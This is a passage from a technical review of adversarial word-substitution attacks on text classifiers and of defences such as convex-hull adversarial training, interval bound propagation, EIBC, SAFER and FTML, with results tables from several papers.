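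The difference between box and hull is much larger in real embeddings. A word and eight synonyms are nine points, so their hull extends in at most eight independent directions, whereas the box around them usually has some width in all 300 coordinates of a GloVe vector. In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) consider the hull the theoretical optimum because it is the smallest convex region that contains every synonym.

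Drawing a separate region for each word also avoids merging whole chains of synonyms. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) found that if every chain of listed synonyms shared one vector, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary would fall into a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". When Dong and colleagues tried this kind of grouping on IMDB, accuracy was 71.3% both with and without an attack.

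### Adversarial training inside the hull

The method that Dong and colleagues propose, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), trains a classifier on the most damaging points it can find in the hull. Every point in the hull of a word $w$ is a weighted average of the vectors of $w$ and its synonyms,

$$\hat{v}(w) = \sum_j \lambda_j \, v(w_j), \qquad \lambda_j = \frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}.$$

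The exponentials keep the weights $\lambda_j$ positive and make them add up to 1, whatever the values of $a_j$. The method can therefore follow the gradient in $a_j$ without leaving the hull. For each training text, it takes ten steps towards the weights that change the classifier's output most. It then adjusts the network, including the word vectors, so that the altered text gets nearly the same output as the original.

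Most points in the hull correspond to no word. The point halfway between "wonderful" and "topping" is $(0.5, 2.5)$, and no attacker can type it. ASCC therefore penalises mixtures during the search by subtracting a multiple of their entropy,

$$-\sum_j \lambda_j \ln \lambda_j,$$

which is 0 if one word has all the weight and 0.69 for an even mixture of two. Without this penalty, a CNN's accuracy under PWWS on IMDB was 61.6%, compared with 75.7% at the strength the researchers chose.

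Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble, a defence from 2020, also uses weighted averages of synonyms. It draws the starting weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates positive numbers that add up to 1. The starting mixtures can be close to real words, but Dong and colleagues object that they may not stay close while the method searches for a damaging mixture. ASCC applies its penalty throughout the search.

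The next table compares training regions on IMDB. Each cell gives clean accuracy, accuracy under the genetic attack and accuracy under PWWS, in percent.

| Region used in training | LSTM | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5, 1.0, 0.2 | 87.2, 7.0, 11.3 |
| Ball | 84.6, 20.1, 11.7 | 84.5, 36.7, 46.2 |
| Box | 76.8, 64.7, 59.6 | 81.0, 75.0, 69.5 |
| Convex hull (ASCC) | 82.5, 79.0, 77.1 | 81.7, 78.2, 76.2 |

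The hull does best under both attacks, but the rows differ in more than the shape of the region. The box rows use interval bound propagation, a training method that aims for provable robustness at the expense of accuracy. The balls may also have been too small. The researchers normalised the vectors and tried radii from 0.1 to 1. If they gave each coordinate a variance of 1, as Miyato and colleagues did, two random words in 300 dimensions would be about 24 apart, and a ball of radius 1 would contain hardly any synonyms.

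ASCC was meant to change how the classifier treats a region, but it also changes the embedding. A mixture depends on the vectors of all its synonyms, so each training step adjusts all of them, even those that do not occur in the text. Dong and colleagues froze the resulting vectors and trained new networks on them in the ordinary way. Under the genetic attack, an LSTM reached 73.4% accuracy, compared with 7.9% for frozen GloVe vectors, and a CNN reached 72.0%, compared with 8.6%.

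Most of the protection therefore transferred with the vectors to networks whose later layers had never been trained against an attack. This result agrees with the frozen-vector experiment on FTML and has the same weakness, because some of the robustness of ASCC's vectors may also come from the labels.

BERT also became more robust, but it lost more clean accuracy than the other two networks. Its accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 16.4% to 70.2%, while its clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 77.5%. Although BERT was the most capable of the three, it had the lowest clean accuracy after this training.

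### Interval bound propagation

Training a classifier against one attack doesn't guarantee robustness to a better attack, and testing it with the same attack can make it look more robust than it is. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) used adversarial examples from HotFlip to train a network that reads film-review sentences character by character. Its accuracy was 74.9% when they attacked it with HotFlip again, allowing up to three typing errors per sentence, but 25.8% when they tried every possible combination of up to three errors.

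Trying every combination soon becomes impossible. According to Jia and colleagues, the median IMDB review has $10^{31}$ permitted rewordings. Interval bound propagation (IBP) instead computes a range for every number in the network that is wide enough to cover all of them. It starts with the box around each word and its synonyms,

$$\ell_j = \min_{w' \in S(w) \cup \{w\}} v(w')_j, \qquad u_j = \max_{w' \in S(w) \cup \{w\}} v(w')_j,$$

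where $j$ runs over the coordinates. It then carries the ranges through the layers. Describe each range by its midpoint $c$ and its half-width $r$. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ and adds $b$ turns them into

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W| \, r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the entries of $W$. A function that never decreases, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, only needs to be applied to the two ends of each range. Jia and colleagues added rules for the multiplications inside an LSTM and for attention, the operation by which some networks weight words against each other. If the lowest possible score of the correct category exceeds the highest possible score of every other category, no permitted rewording can change the label.

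IBP loses precision on the better of the two toy classifiers, $s = x + y - 2.5$, when the synonyms are far apart. With "topping" at $(-1, 4)$, the midpoints are 0.5 and 2.5 and both half-widths are 1.5. The sum $x + y$ then has a midpoint of 3 and a half-width of 3, so IBP bounds the score between −2.5 and 3.5. This range includes both signs, so the proof fails, even though both words score 0.5. The bounds are this loose because the box treats the coordinates as independent. It includes combinations that no word has, such as a low first coordinate with a low second one. With "topping" at $(1.9, 1.1)$, the half-widths shrink to 0.05, the score stays between 0.4 and 0.6, and the proof succeeds.

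Replacing each word's $x$ and $y$ with $x + y$ and $x - y$ before drawing the box can also make the proof work. "Wonderful" moves to $(3, 1)$, "topping" to $(3, -5)$ and "boring" to $(2, 0)$. The new box has no width in the first coordinate, so it excludes "boring", and the score is 0.5 throughout the box. The two synonyms are still far apart, but they now differ along only one axis.

Jia and colleagues let the network learn such a transformation. They passed each fixed GloVe vector through an extra layer and drew the boxes around the results. Without that layer, or with the boxes drawn before it was applied, they could not train a CNN to a certified accuracy above 52.2% on the reviews set aside for tuning. With the boxes drawn after the layer was applied, the CNN reached at least 72.5%.

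### Training for a proof

Ordinary networks almost never pass this test, so both groups trained theirs to pass it. In the version by Jia and colleagues, the loss for each text is

$$(1 - \kappa) \, L + \kappa \, L_{\text{worst}},$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss, $L_{\text{worst}}$ is an upper limit on the loss computed from the ranges, and $\kappa$ sets the balance. Training begins with boxes of zero width and gradually enlarges them to full size. Using full-size boxes from the start cost the CNN about five percentage points of certified accuracy. The following results are for a CNN on 1,000 IMDB reviews.

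| Training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With random rewordings added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The share of reviews that the network classifies correctly under every permitted rewording lies between the two columns, because the attack can miss a damaging combination of substitutions and loose bounds can fail to certify a review that is safe. For the network trained with interval bounds, the columns differ by less than one percentage point. The ordinary network's certified accuracy of 0.1% partly reflects loose bounds, but at most 7.9% of the reviews could be safe, since the network misclassified the rest under attack.

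The proof is also fast to compute, taking five seconds for all 1,000 reviews, while the genetic attack took more than three hours. However, clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. The network reached only 86% on its training reviews, and making it deeper or wider did not help. The researchers suggest that the many permitted rewordings add noise, and that tighter bounds might recover some of the loss.

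### Distant synonyms loosen the bounds

The rule for half-widths shows how distance between synonyms affects the whole calculation. After $K$ layers with ReLU between them, the half-widths are at most

$$|W_K| \cdots |W_2| \, |W_1| \, r_0,$$

where $r_0$ contains the half-widths of the boxes around the words. Halving the boxes halves this limit. The product resembles the steepness in the single-word bound, but taking absolute values prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling out, so it is usually larger. It also tends to grow with every layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention (2022)* reports that the ranges become too loose to be of any use in BERT.

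Huang and colleagues tested whether distance was the cause. They certified film-review sentences from SST against a limited number of synonym replacements. A box around each word would have allowed an attacker to replace every word at once, so they instead took the vector of every sentence with one replacement and moved it $\delta$ times as far from the original sentence. They used the hull of these points, which contains every sentence with up to $\delta$ replacements. The method passes each corner of the hull through the first layer separately and computes ranges only afterwards, which avoids the loss of precision in the toy example, at least for one layer.

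Even so, the researchers could certify few sentences for networks with ordinary training. They suspected that the region was too large because GloVe places synonyms far apart, so they repeated the experiment with counter-fitted vectors. The number of sentences they could certify rose by up to 33.2%, and the largest gain came with an ordinarily trained network and a single word replacement.

Accuracy also rose when the researchers tried every combination of replacements. This check involves no bounds, so the classifier itself had become safer, whereas tighter bounds alone would only have increased the number of proofs. Accuracy on unaltered text fell slightly. Unlike FTML, counter-fitting leaves many synonyms noticeably apart, so synonyms evidently don't have to nearly coincide for a classifier to benefit.

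The test favours counter-fitting in one respect. Huang and colleagues took the permitted replacements from the paraphrase database PPDB, which also supplied synonyms for counter-fitting, so counter-fitting had already moved many of the tested pairs closer together.

Training with interval bounds is meant to make the later layers steady over each word's box, but it also shrinks the boxes. Jia and colleagues measured the average width of each word's box relative to the spread of the whole vocabulary. Among words that had synonyms, the box was smaller than in GloVe for 78.2% after interval training, compared with 54.5% after ordinary training.

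### Shrinking the boxes on purpose

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, train the vectors for small boxes directly. Their Embedding Interval Bound Constraint (EIBC) builds on FTML, which two of the researchers had helped to develop, but measures the width of a box where FTML averages distances. For a word $w$, the width is

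$$B(w) = \sum_j \max_{w' \in S(w)} \bigl| v(w)_j - v(w')_j \bigr|,$$

the largest difference from any synonym in each coordinate, added up over all coordinates. The loss is then

$$B(w) - \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{u \in N} \min\bigl(d_1(w, u), \alpha\bigr) + \alpha,$$

where $d_1$ is Manhattan distance, and the random sample $N$ and the cap $\alpha$, here set to 10, work as in FTML.

"Wonderful" and "topping" differ by 3 in each coordinate, so the width is 6. If "boring" is the only random word, its Manhattan distance of 1 gives a loss of $6 - 1 + 10 = 15$. Adding a nearer synonym at $(2.5, 0)$ leaves the loss at 15, because it differs from "wonderful" by 0.5 and 1, less than "topping" does in either coordinate. EIBC concentrates on the synonyms that stretch the box, whereas an average would also fall if the nearer synonym moved closer.

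The paper supports the method with a theorem. Let $y$ be the correct category and $c$ another one, and write $\underline{s}$ and $\overline{s}$ for the lowest and highest scores that IBP allows. The proof of the label succeeds if $\overline{s}_c < \underline{s}_y$, which one can rewrite as

$$(\overline{s}_c - s_c) + (s_y - \underline{s}_y) < s_y - s_c.$$

The right side is the margin of the unaltered text, and the left side is the uncertainty that the boxes introduce. The theorem shows that this uncertainty is at most the largest difference between a word and a synonym in the embedding, multiplied by a constant that depends on the later layers. Bringing synonyms closer together therefore lowers this upper bound.

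One step of the published proof is not quite right, because it calculates the distance to the upper end of a range from the distance to the upper end in the previous layer, and a negative weight swaps the upper and lower ends. Using the larger of the distances to the two ends at each layer fixes the proof, since the same quantity bounds both.

The theorem holds only if the later layers and the margin stay fixed, and in practice both change. Moving the vectors also changes the scores of the unaltered text, so the margin could shrink as fast as the uncertainty. Training could also cancel the gain, because halving all the vectors and doubling the next layer's weights leaves every score and range unchanged. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee higher certified accuracy. Pushing other words away discourages both outcomes, but how well that works has to be tested by experiment.

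### Certified accuracy with and without EIBC

Wang and colleagues certified CNNs on three collections of reviews, allowing up to eight synonyms per word from counter-fitted vectors.

| Training | IMDB | Yelp (two labels) | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 76.73% | 88.72% | 69.15% |
| EIBC, then ordinary training | 72.37% | 89.51% | 66.86% |
| EIBC and IBP | 84.78% | 93.66% | 76.95% |

Adding EIBC to IBP raised certified accuracy by about eight percentage points on IMDB and SST-2 and by about five on Yelp, with half as many passes through the training texts. The network's design probably doesn't explain the gain on IMDB, because a simpler CNN improved by almost the same amount, from 76.00% to 84.40%.

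The middle row shows the embedding's role more clearly. The researchers trained the vectors with only the EIBC loss, which uses no labels, then froze them and trained the later layers in the ordinary way. Unlike the FTML and ASCC vectors, these can't get any of their robustness from labels, yet 72.37% of IMDB reviews were still certified. In tests by Jia and colleagues, the figure for a CNN with ordinary training was 0.1%. Under the genetic attack, the network with EIBC vectors scored 77.1%, compared with 8.0% for one with ordinary training throughout.

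However, the high figure in the middle row depends on stopping training early. The later layers had only one pass of ordinary training, and further passes lowered certified accuracy. The vectors stayed frozen during those passes, so the distances between synonyms did not change, and the later layers must have become more sensitive to those distances.

Incomplete synonym lists also remain a weak point. To test this, the researchers trained on a random subset of each word's synonyms and certified over the full set. As the subset shrank, certified accuracy fell quickly for IBP but stayed fairly stable for EIBC with ordinary training. One likely reason is that synonyms share other synonyms. If training pulls both "wonderful" and "marvellous" towards "splendid", they move closer together even if they aren't listed as synonyms of each other. But the omitted synonyms came from the same counter-fitted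 vectors as the rest, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work with a different thesaurus.

### Certifying by random substitution

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certifies a classifier without boxes or hulls, using only the labels it assigns. It rewords a text at random many times, replacing each word $w$ with one drawn from a set $P_w$ of up to 100 related words. The classifier labels every version, and the most frequent label becomes the prediction.

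The proof relies on how much these sets overlap. Suppose an attacker replaces "wonderful" with "marvellous". If the two words have 98 of their 100 related words in common, the random rewording produces the same results 98% of the time, whichever of them the attacker left in the text. Let $q_w$ be the smallest such overlap between $w$ and any of its synonyms. If the attacker may replace every word, the share of votes for any label can change by at most

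$$Q = 1 - \prod_i q_{w_i}.$$

The winning label is safe if it leads the runner-up by more than $2Q$, since the attack can take at most $Q$ from the winner and add at most $Q$ to the runner-up. With ten replaceable words and an overlap of 0.98 each, $Q$ is 0.18 and the winner needs a lead of 37 percentage points. With forty such words, $2Q$ exceeds 1, so no lead is large enough.

Long reviews therefore need almost perfect overlap, which Ye and colleagues' way of building the sets often provides. They group words connected by chains of synonyms, and all the words in a group of 100 or fewer get the same set, so substitutions within that group cannot change the vote. For a word $w$ in a larger group, the method picks the 100 words whose vectors are most similar to that of $w$. These vectors need not be the classifier's own, so the proof does not depend on distances in the classifier's embedding.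 Those distances can still affect the result, because a classifier that responds very differently to synonyms will give divided votes.

Larger sets overlap more but also mix in more unsuitable words, as a test with a CNN on IMDB shows.

| Largest size of $P_w$ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

The region is again too large, because the list includes unrelated words just as the box included unrelated points. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* makes a similar criticism, reporting a case in which SAFER's clean accuracy had to drop from 96% to 82% to gain some robustness.

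SAFER's advantage is that it works with any classifier, including BERT, for which Ye and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB. Its certificates are statistical because it estimates vote shares from a sample of rewordings. Unlike IBP, it therefore has a small accepted risk, such as 1%, of certifying a text that is not safe.

Comparing certified accuracy across papers is risky. Wang and colleagues list SAFER with BERT at 69.20% on IMDB, a figure taken from the causal intervention paper and 18 points below the original result. Jia and colleagues reported 74.2% for their version of IBP, but the EIBC paper lists it at 67.83% and the SAFER paper at 79.74%. The papers do not all build their synonym sets in the same way, and a larger set makes a certificate harder to obtain. The 84.3% that Bouri and Saoud reported for IMDB in 2025 is close to EIBC's 84.78%, but we cannot tell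 which method is stronger without a shared synonym set.

### The embedding gap

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between a region of an embedding and the sentences it should represent. This gap can make a certificate for the region worthless in two ways. The region may contain hardly any real sentences, so the proof covers mostly empty space, such as the point halfway between "wonderful" and "topping". Or it may contain sentences that mean something else, so the proof guarantees the wrong label for them. For example, the box around "wonderful" and "topping" also contains "boring".

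Their own examples come from programs that must recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. One user writes, in effect, that they like chatting to humans and asks, "are you one?" A language model asked to rephrase this produced a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation, not whether the listener is human. If the vector of that new sentence falls inside the certified region, the program is guaranteed to misclassify it as a question about being human.

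Casadio and colleagues work with vectors for whole sentences. They measure verifiability, the share of regions for which a proof succeeds, and generalisability, how well the regions capture new sentences with the same meaning. With balls around single sentences, they found a trade-off between the two, because a smaller ball is easier to certify but contains fewer new sentences.

Regions drawn around a sentence and its actual rewordings did better on both measures. The regions are boxes because finding an exact hull in so many dimensions takes too much computation. The researchers rotate each box to fit the sentences more tightly, much as the change to $x + y$ and $x - y$ did for "wonderful" and "topping". They compared volumes and concluded that the improvement came partly from the boxes' size and partly from their shape. Training the classifier on the worst points inside these boxes raised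 verifiability further, and was more effective than adding reworded sentences to the training data or training on balls.

Casadio and colleagues also avoid the problem of depth in modern language models. Interval bounds become too loose to prove much in networks of more than about ten layers, so they leave the large model that produces the sentence vectors out of the proof and certify only a small network that sorts those vectors into categories. If the large model maps a harmless rewording to a distant point outside the certified region, the certificate does not cover it. The researchers can only estimate from samples how often this happens, because they have no way to turn a region back into a list of sentences.

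## Other explanations, and models that read words in context

Replacing "wonderful" with "topping" changes the word's vector, but it also swaps a common word for a rare one and creates a phrase, "a topping film", that probably never appeared in the classifier's training data. Some researchers therefore attribute the errors to the rarity of the new words and phrases. Others argue that altered texts no longer resemble natural ones, so the classifier has to process text unlike what it was trained on.

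Much of the evidence about distance between word vectors comes from CNNs and LSTMs with static vectors. A model such as BERT can use the rest of the sentence to interpret "topping", so a badly placed vector might do less harm.

### Attacks insert rarer words

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, counted how often the words that attacks remove, and the words they insert, appear in the classifier's training texts. They ran PWWS, the genetic attack and two baselines that pick the words to replace at random. One inserts a random WordNet synonym, and the other the synonym that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label.

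When PWWS attacked RoBERTa on IMDB reviews, the natural logarithm of the count averaged 6.9 for the words it removed and 4.4 for those it inserted, corresponding to about 1,000 and 80 occurrences. The difference appeared for every attack, on both SST-2 and IMDB, and in a CNN, an LSTM and RoBERTa.

Random synonyms were rarer still. The average log frequency fell from 7.6 to 3.4, or from about 2,000 occurrences to 30, yet RoBERTa classified 87.3% of the reviews correctly, compared with 93.4% before any change and 41.0% under PWWS. Most synonyms of a common word are rarer than the word, so almost any substitution would be expected to lower frequency, and that drop alone can't explain why some substitutions change the label.

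The two baselines allow a closer comparison because they use the same synonym lists and differ only in which synonym they pick. The table gives the average log frequency of the inserted words on IMDB, excluding words that never occur in the training texts.

| Network | Random synonym | Most damaging synonym |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| LSTM | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| RoBERTa | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The synonyms that did the most damage to the LSTM were about a third as common as random ones. The difference was smaller for the CNN, and there was none for RoBERTa. Rarity therefore seems to add to the damage in the LSTM and CNN, which both started from GloVe vectors. RoBERTa splits rare words into more common pieces, which may be why it showed no difference.

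Mozes and colleagues used the frequency difference to build a defence. Their method replaces each rare word in a text with the most frequent related word, taken from WordNet or from the word's neighbours in GloVe. If the classifier's confidence in its label then falls by more than a set amount, the method flags the text as adversarial. On IMDB, the replacements raised the CNN's accuracy on texts altered by PWWS from 10.2% to 70.2%, and RoBERTa's from 41.0% to 75.4%. Accuracy on unaltered texts hardly changed on IMDB but fell by two or three percentage points on SST-2.

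This does not prove that rarity caused the errors, because the replacements often just undo the attack. PWWS had turned "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" into "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which RoBERTa labelled negative. The defence changed "impertinent" back to "smart" and "odoriferous" back to "sweet", which would have restored the correct label whatever had made the substitutions harmful. Like SEM, the method removes both the distance between two words and their difference in frequency.

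### Rare combinations of common words

A substitute can be common and still produce an unusual phrase. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, therefore counted n-grams, sequences of $n$ neighbouring words. If $\phi(g)$ is the number of times an n-gram $g$ occurs in the training texts, the n-gram frequency of a text of $L$ words is the average

$$\Phi_n(x) = \frac{1}{L - n + 1} \sum_{i=1}^{L-n+1} \phi(g_i).$$

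One of their examples replaces "impressed" with "stunning" in a film review. "Stunning" is more common in the training texts, with 22 occurrences against 6. But the two-word sequences that "impressed" forms with the words before and after it had occurred once and four times, while those that "stunning" forms with the same words had never occurred.

The researchers ran six attacks against a CNN, an LSTM and BERT on IMDB and AG News. They compared the n-gram frequency of each text before and after each attack.

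| Length of sequence | Frequency fell | Unchanged | Frequency rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 91.3% | 0.8% | 8.0% |
| 2 words | 93.5% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| 3 words | 87.3% | 10.6% | 2.2% |
| 4 words | 72.6% | 26.2% | 1.2% |

These percentages need to be compared with a baseline of random synonym substitution. Mozes and colleagues' results for single words make it quite likely that random synonyms also lower the frequency of nine texts in ten. If they do, the percentages don't show that the attacks favor rare sequences any more than random substitution does.

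In a second, better-controlled experiment, Lu and colleagues randomly reworded each IMDB test review twice, once to lower its n-gram frequency and once to raise it. A CNN was about as confident in the correct label for the higher-frequency versions as for the originals, and less confident for the lower-frequency ones. Both versions contain random substitutions, so the difference points to frequency or something correlated with it. Distance between the word vectors may be one such factor, since rare words tend to lie in a different region of the embedding, and the experiment did not hold that distance constant.

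Lu and colleagues also trained classifiers on rare sequences. They modified a defence that trains on weighted averages of a word and its synonyms, changing how the weights are chosen. The usual version follows the gradient towards the weights that most increase the loss. Their version shifts weight towards synonyms that form rarer word pairs. Averaged over three attacks and three networks on IMDB, accuracy under attack was 10.7% with ordinary training, 68.2% with the gradient version and 69.3% with the word-pair version. On AG News the figures were 59.1%, 86.1% and 85.5%. The CNN's clean accuracy on IMDB was 87.6% with the word-pair version and 83.8% with the gradient version.

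A training method that ignores the loss can therefore find mixtures about as useful as the worst-case ones. But those mixtures still lie in the region that the synonyms span, and using them trains the classifier to keep its output steady there. The comparison lacks a version with random weights, which would show how much the choice of rare sequences contributes. A separate test on AG News, which simply added rarer rewordings to the training texts, gives a hint of that contribution. Selecting rewordings by the rarity of their word pairs gave the best protection. Longer sequences did worse, presumably because almost any substitution produces a rarer four-word sequence, so selecting by frequency is close to selecting at random.

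### Texts that leave the region of natural text

BERT's last layers represent a whole text as a vector of 768 numbers, but natural texts may fill only a small part of the space of possible vectors. A manifold is a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space containing it, such as the two-dimensional surface of a globe. According to the off-manifold conjecture, which comes from research on images, natural examples lie on or near a manifold and adversarial ones leave it. The classifier would then have to label a vector in a region that contained no training examples.

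Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, tested the conjecture on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, a similar model. They trained one network to produce artificial text vectors and a second one to tell these from real ones, until the first network's output approximated the natural region. For a new text with vector $t$, they drew a number of artificial vectors, took the nearest one, $\hat t$, and used

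$$\lVert t - \hat t \rVert$$

as the text's distance from the natural region.

They compared three versions of IMDB test reviews: the originals, versions that BERT-Attack had altered successfully, and versions with the same share of words replaced by random synonyms. The random versions lay about as close to the natural region as the originals, but the adversarial versions lay clearly further away in all three models. A model that reads words in context can apparently tolerate most synonym substitutions, which is consistent with RoBERTa's 87.3% accuracy on randomly altered reviews.

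This is good evidence that successful attacks produce unusual text vectors, but the vectors may be unusual because the label changed. Natural reviews form separate clusters, and positive and negative reviews are probably in different ones. An attack moves a review from one cluster towards another and stops once the label changes, which may leave the review in the sparse area between them. A successful attack could therefore end up off the manifold whether the damage came from rare words, distant vectors or anything else. The control also differs from the attack because BERT-Attack takes its replacements from a masked language model, and many of those are not synonyms.

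The defence that Nguyen and Luu built on this finding replaces $t$ with $\hat t$ before the final classification. On IMDB it raised BERT's accuracy under PWWS from 6.5% to 38.7% and RoBERTa's from 4.4% to 60.5%, with practically no change in clean accuracy. The separate clusters were essential. When the researchers used a generating network that can only produce one connected region, BERT's accuracy under BERT-Attack fell from 33.7% to 4.3%. A connected region includes the gaps between clusters, so an altered review can stay in a gap. The method also draws its artificial vectors at random, which makes the scores fluctuate and may interfere with attacks that rely on them.

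A text's vulnerability must depend on the permitted substitutions as well as on the text. If it depended on the text alone, for instance because some reviews sit close to the edge of a cluster, different attacks should succeed easily on the same reviews. In *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, Raina and Gales (2023) tested four attacks on four BERT-type models. They called a text attackable if a very small change in meaning, as scored by the attack's own similarity measure, was enough to change the label. They found little overlap between the texts that were attackable under different attacks, and attributed this to the attacks' different definitions of a small change.

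### A rare synonym nearby, a common one far away

The effects of distance and frequency are hard to separate in ordinary attacks, because rare synonyms often have distant vectors too. The two explanations make opposite predictions only for synonyms that are rare but close, or common but distant. "Picture" may be a common but distant synonym for "film".

| Synonym | If distance causes the errors | If rarity causes the errors | If leaving the natural region causes them |
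|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but close | Label usually stays | Label often changes | Depends on the whole text |
| Common but far | Label often changes | Label usually stays | Depends on the whole text |

A test would sort valid synonym pairs into these groups, substitute them in the same reviews and count how many labels change. Neither frequency study did this, and the experiments that moved synonyms closer together did not sort their pairs by frequency.

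Mozes and colleagues came closest when they restricted their attacks to synonyms as common as the original words. The attacks became much weaker, but the restriction also left fewer synonyms to choose from, which may also have weakened them. The researchers describe the experiment as preliminary. A fairer test would compare the restricted attack with one that has equally few synonyms, drawn at random.

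A static-vector network receives no information about a word except its vector. If a rare synonym had exactly the same vector as the word it replaces, the output could not change. Rarity can therefore weaken the classifier only through the vectors. A rare word may get a poor position in the embedding, or the later layers may have been trained on so few texts with vectors in that area that their scores there are arbitrary. Rarity and distance would then be steps in the same process, and it would be misleading to ask which is the real cause.

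The frozen-vector experiment by Yang and colleagues is consistent with this. FTML moved the rare synonyms close to the words they could replace without changing how rare they were, and a CNN whose later layers were trained in the ordinary way then withstood most attacks. This result fills in the first row of the table, at least for very small distances.

The second row is still unexplained. In Lu and colleagues' data, about 8% of the adversarial texts had a higher average word frequency than the originals, and about 4% had a higher frequency of word pairs. The researchers say they do not fully understand the latter group. A useful next step would be to check whether these texts contain common synonyms with distant vectors.

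### What context can correct

In BERT, attention computes a new vector for each word from the vectors of all the words in the text. A much simplified version would replace each vector in a two-word text with the average of both. In the toy embedding from the beginning, "wonderful" and "topping" are 7.07 apart. After averaging with the vector of "film", the first word's vectors in "wonderful film" and "topping film" are only 3.54 apart. But the vectors of "film" in the two texts, which were identical before averaging, are now also 3.54 apart, even though the attacker didn't change that word.

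Real attention can do better than a plain average because its weights depend on the words. If a text also mentions a director and a cast, BERT can emphasise the part of the vector for "picture" that concerns films and suppress the part that concerns paintings. By the upper layers, the vectors for "picture" and "film" may be close together in that text, although their static vectors are not.

However, context can only help a model select a sense it has learned. BERT learned from a large amount of unlabelled text, but if "topping" nearly always means a garnish there, it has had little chance to learn that "a topping film" is praise. It might infer from the grammar that the word is an adjective, and from the rest of a long review that it is favourable, but a short review provides little evidence.

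Models that read words in context also apply that context only after looking up vectors in a static input table, which does not have an entry for every word. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, and a program called a tokenizer splits any other word into pieces that have entries. For instance, "unquestionably" might become "un", "question" and "ably" (an invented split). Replacing "definitely" with "unquestionably" would then replace one vector with three, so the table would have no single distance between the two words. Moving the vector of "question" to bring the pieces closer to "definitely" would also affect every other word that contains that piece.

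### FTML on BERT

Yang and colleagues solved the problem of split words by adding whole words to BERT's vocabulary. Each new word's vector started as the average of its pieces' vectors. They then trained BERT with FTML, applying FTML's word loss only to the static input vectors. The table shows the results on IMDB in percent. The attack and defence used the same synonym sets.

| Training | Clean | PWWS | PSO | GA | HLA |
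|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4 | 16.6 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| SEM | 89.9 | 72.3 | 69.2 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
| ASCC | 81.3 | 65.1 | 63.1 | 65.4 | 69.5 |
| FTML | 91.3 | 81.2 | 80.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| Ordinary, with BERT's vectors frozen | 92.5 | 22.0 | 8.2 | 12.6 | 7.0 |
| Ordinary, with FTML vectors frozen | 90.3 | 79.7 | 79.0 | 80.4 | 82.5 |

In the first row, where the models have no defence, BERT's accuracy under PWWS is 16.6% and the CNN's is 0.6%. Under PSO, which searches more thoroughly, BERT's is 1.9% and the CNN's is 1.4%. Reading words in context evidently makes damaging combinations of substitutions harder to find, but they still exist for most reviews.

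The last two rows repeat the experiment with frozen vectors. Changing the static vectors at the input raised accuracy under PWWS from 22.0% to 79.7%, almost as much as full FTML training. If BERT's layers could reliably correct misplaced synonyms from context, this change should have made much less difference. The same reservations apply as with CNNs, since the attacker could use only synonyms that FTML had moved, and the vectors may contain information from the labels.

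FTML also raised accuracy under PWWS on the two larger collections, from 2.4% to 55.4% on Yelp-5 and from 20.7% to 70.0% on Yahoo! Answers. Clean accuracy fell by a little over two percentage points on each. On IMDB, a pass through the training texts took 12 minutes with FTML, 11 with ordinary training and 100 with ASCC.

Weaker repairs did much worse against some attacks than others. When FTML used Chebyshev distance, BERT's accuracy was 57.5% under PWWS but 22.2% under HLA. With a contrastive loss, the figures were 71.9% and 63.3%. With Euclidean distance, accuracy differed by about three points across the four attacks. Testing with PWWS alone would have made the weaker repairs look considerably better than they are.

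The number of whole words in the vocabulary had a large effect.

| Whole words included | Size of vocabulary | Accuracy under PWWS with FTML |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 43,549 | 64.7% |
| 35,000 | 47,387 | 68.9% |
| 40,000 | 51,402 | 75.7% |
| 45,000 | 55,523 | 77.3% |
| 50,000 | 59,734 | 81.2% |

The full set contains the 50,000 most frequent words in the dataset, so the smaller sets presumably leave out the rarest ones. While a word is still split into pieces, FTML cannot move it towards its synonyms, and an attacker can use it. Including the last 20,000 words raised accuracy by 16.5 points. Those words remained just as rare in the training reviews, so this is another case where changing the vectors made rare substitutes much less harmful.

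Adding a word to the vocabulary also stops the tokenizer from splitting it, which might help by itself. Yang and colleagues trained BERT with the larger vocabularies but without FTML, and clean accuracy stayed between 92.2% and 92.5%. They don't report those models' accuracy under attack, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from just keeping words whole.

### Distance in the deeper layers

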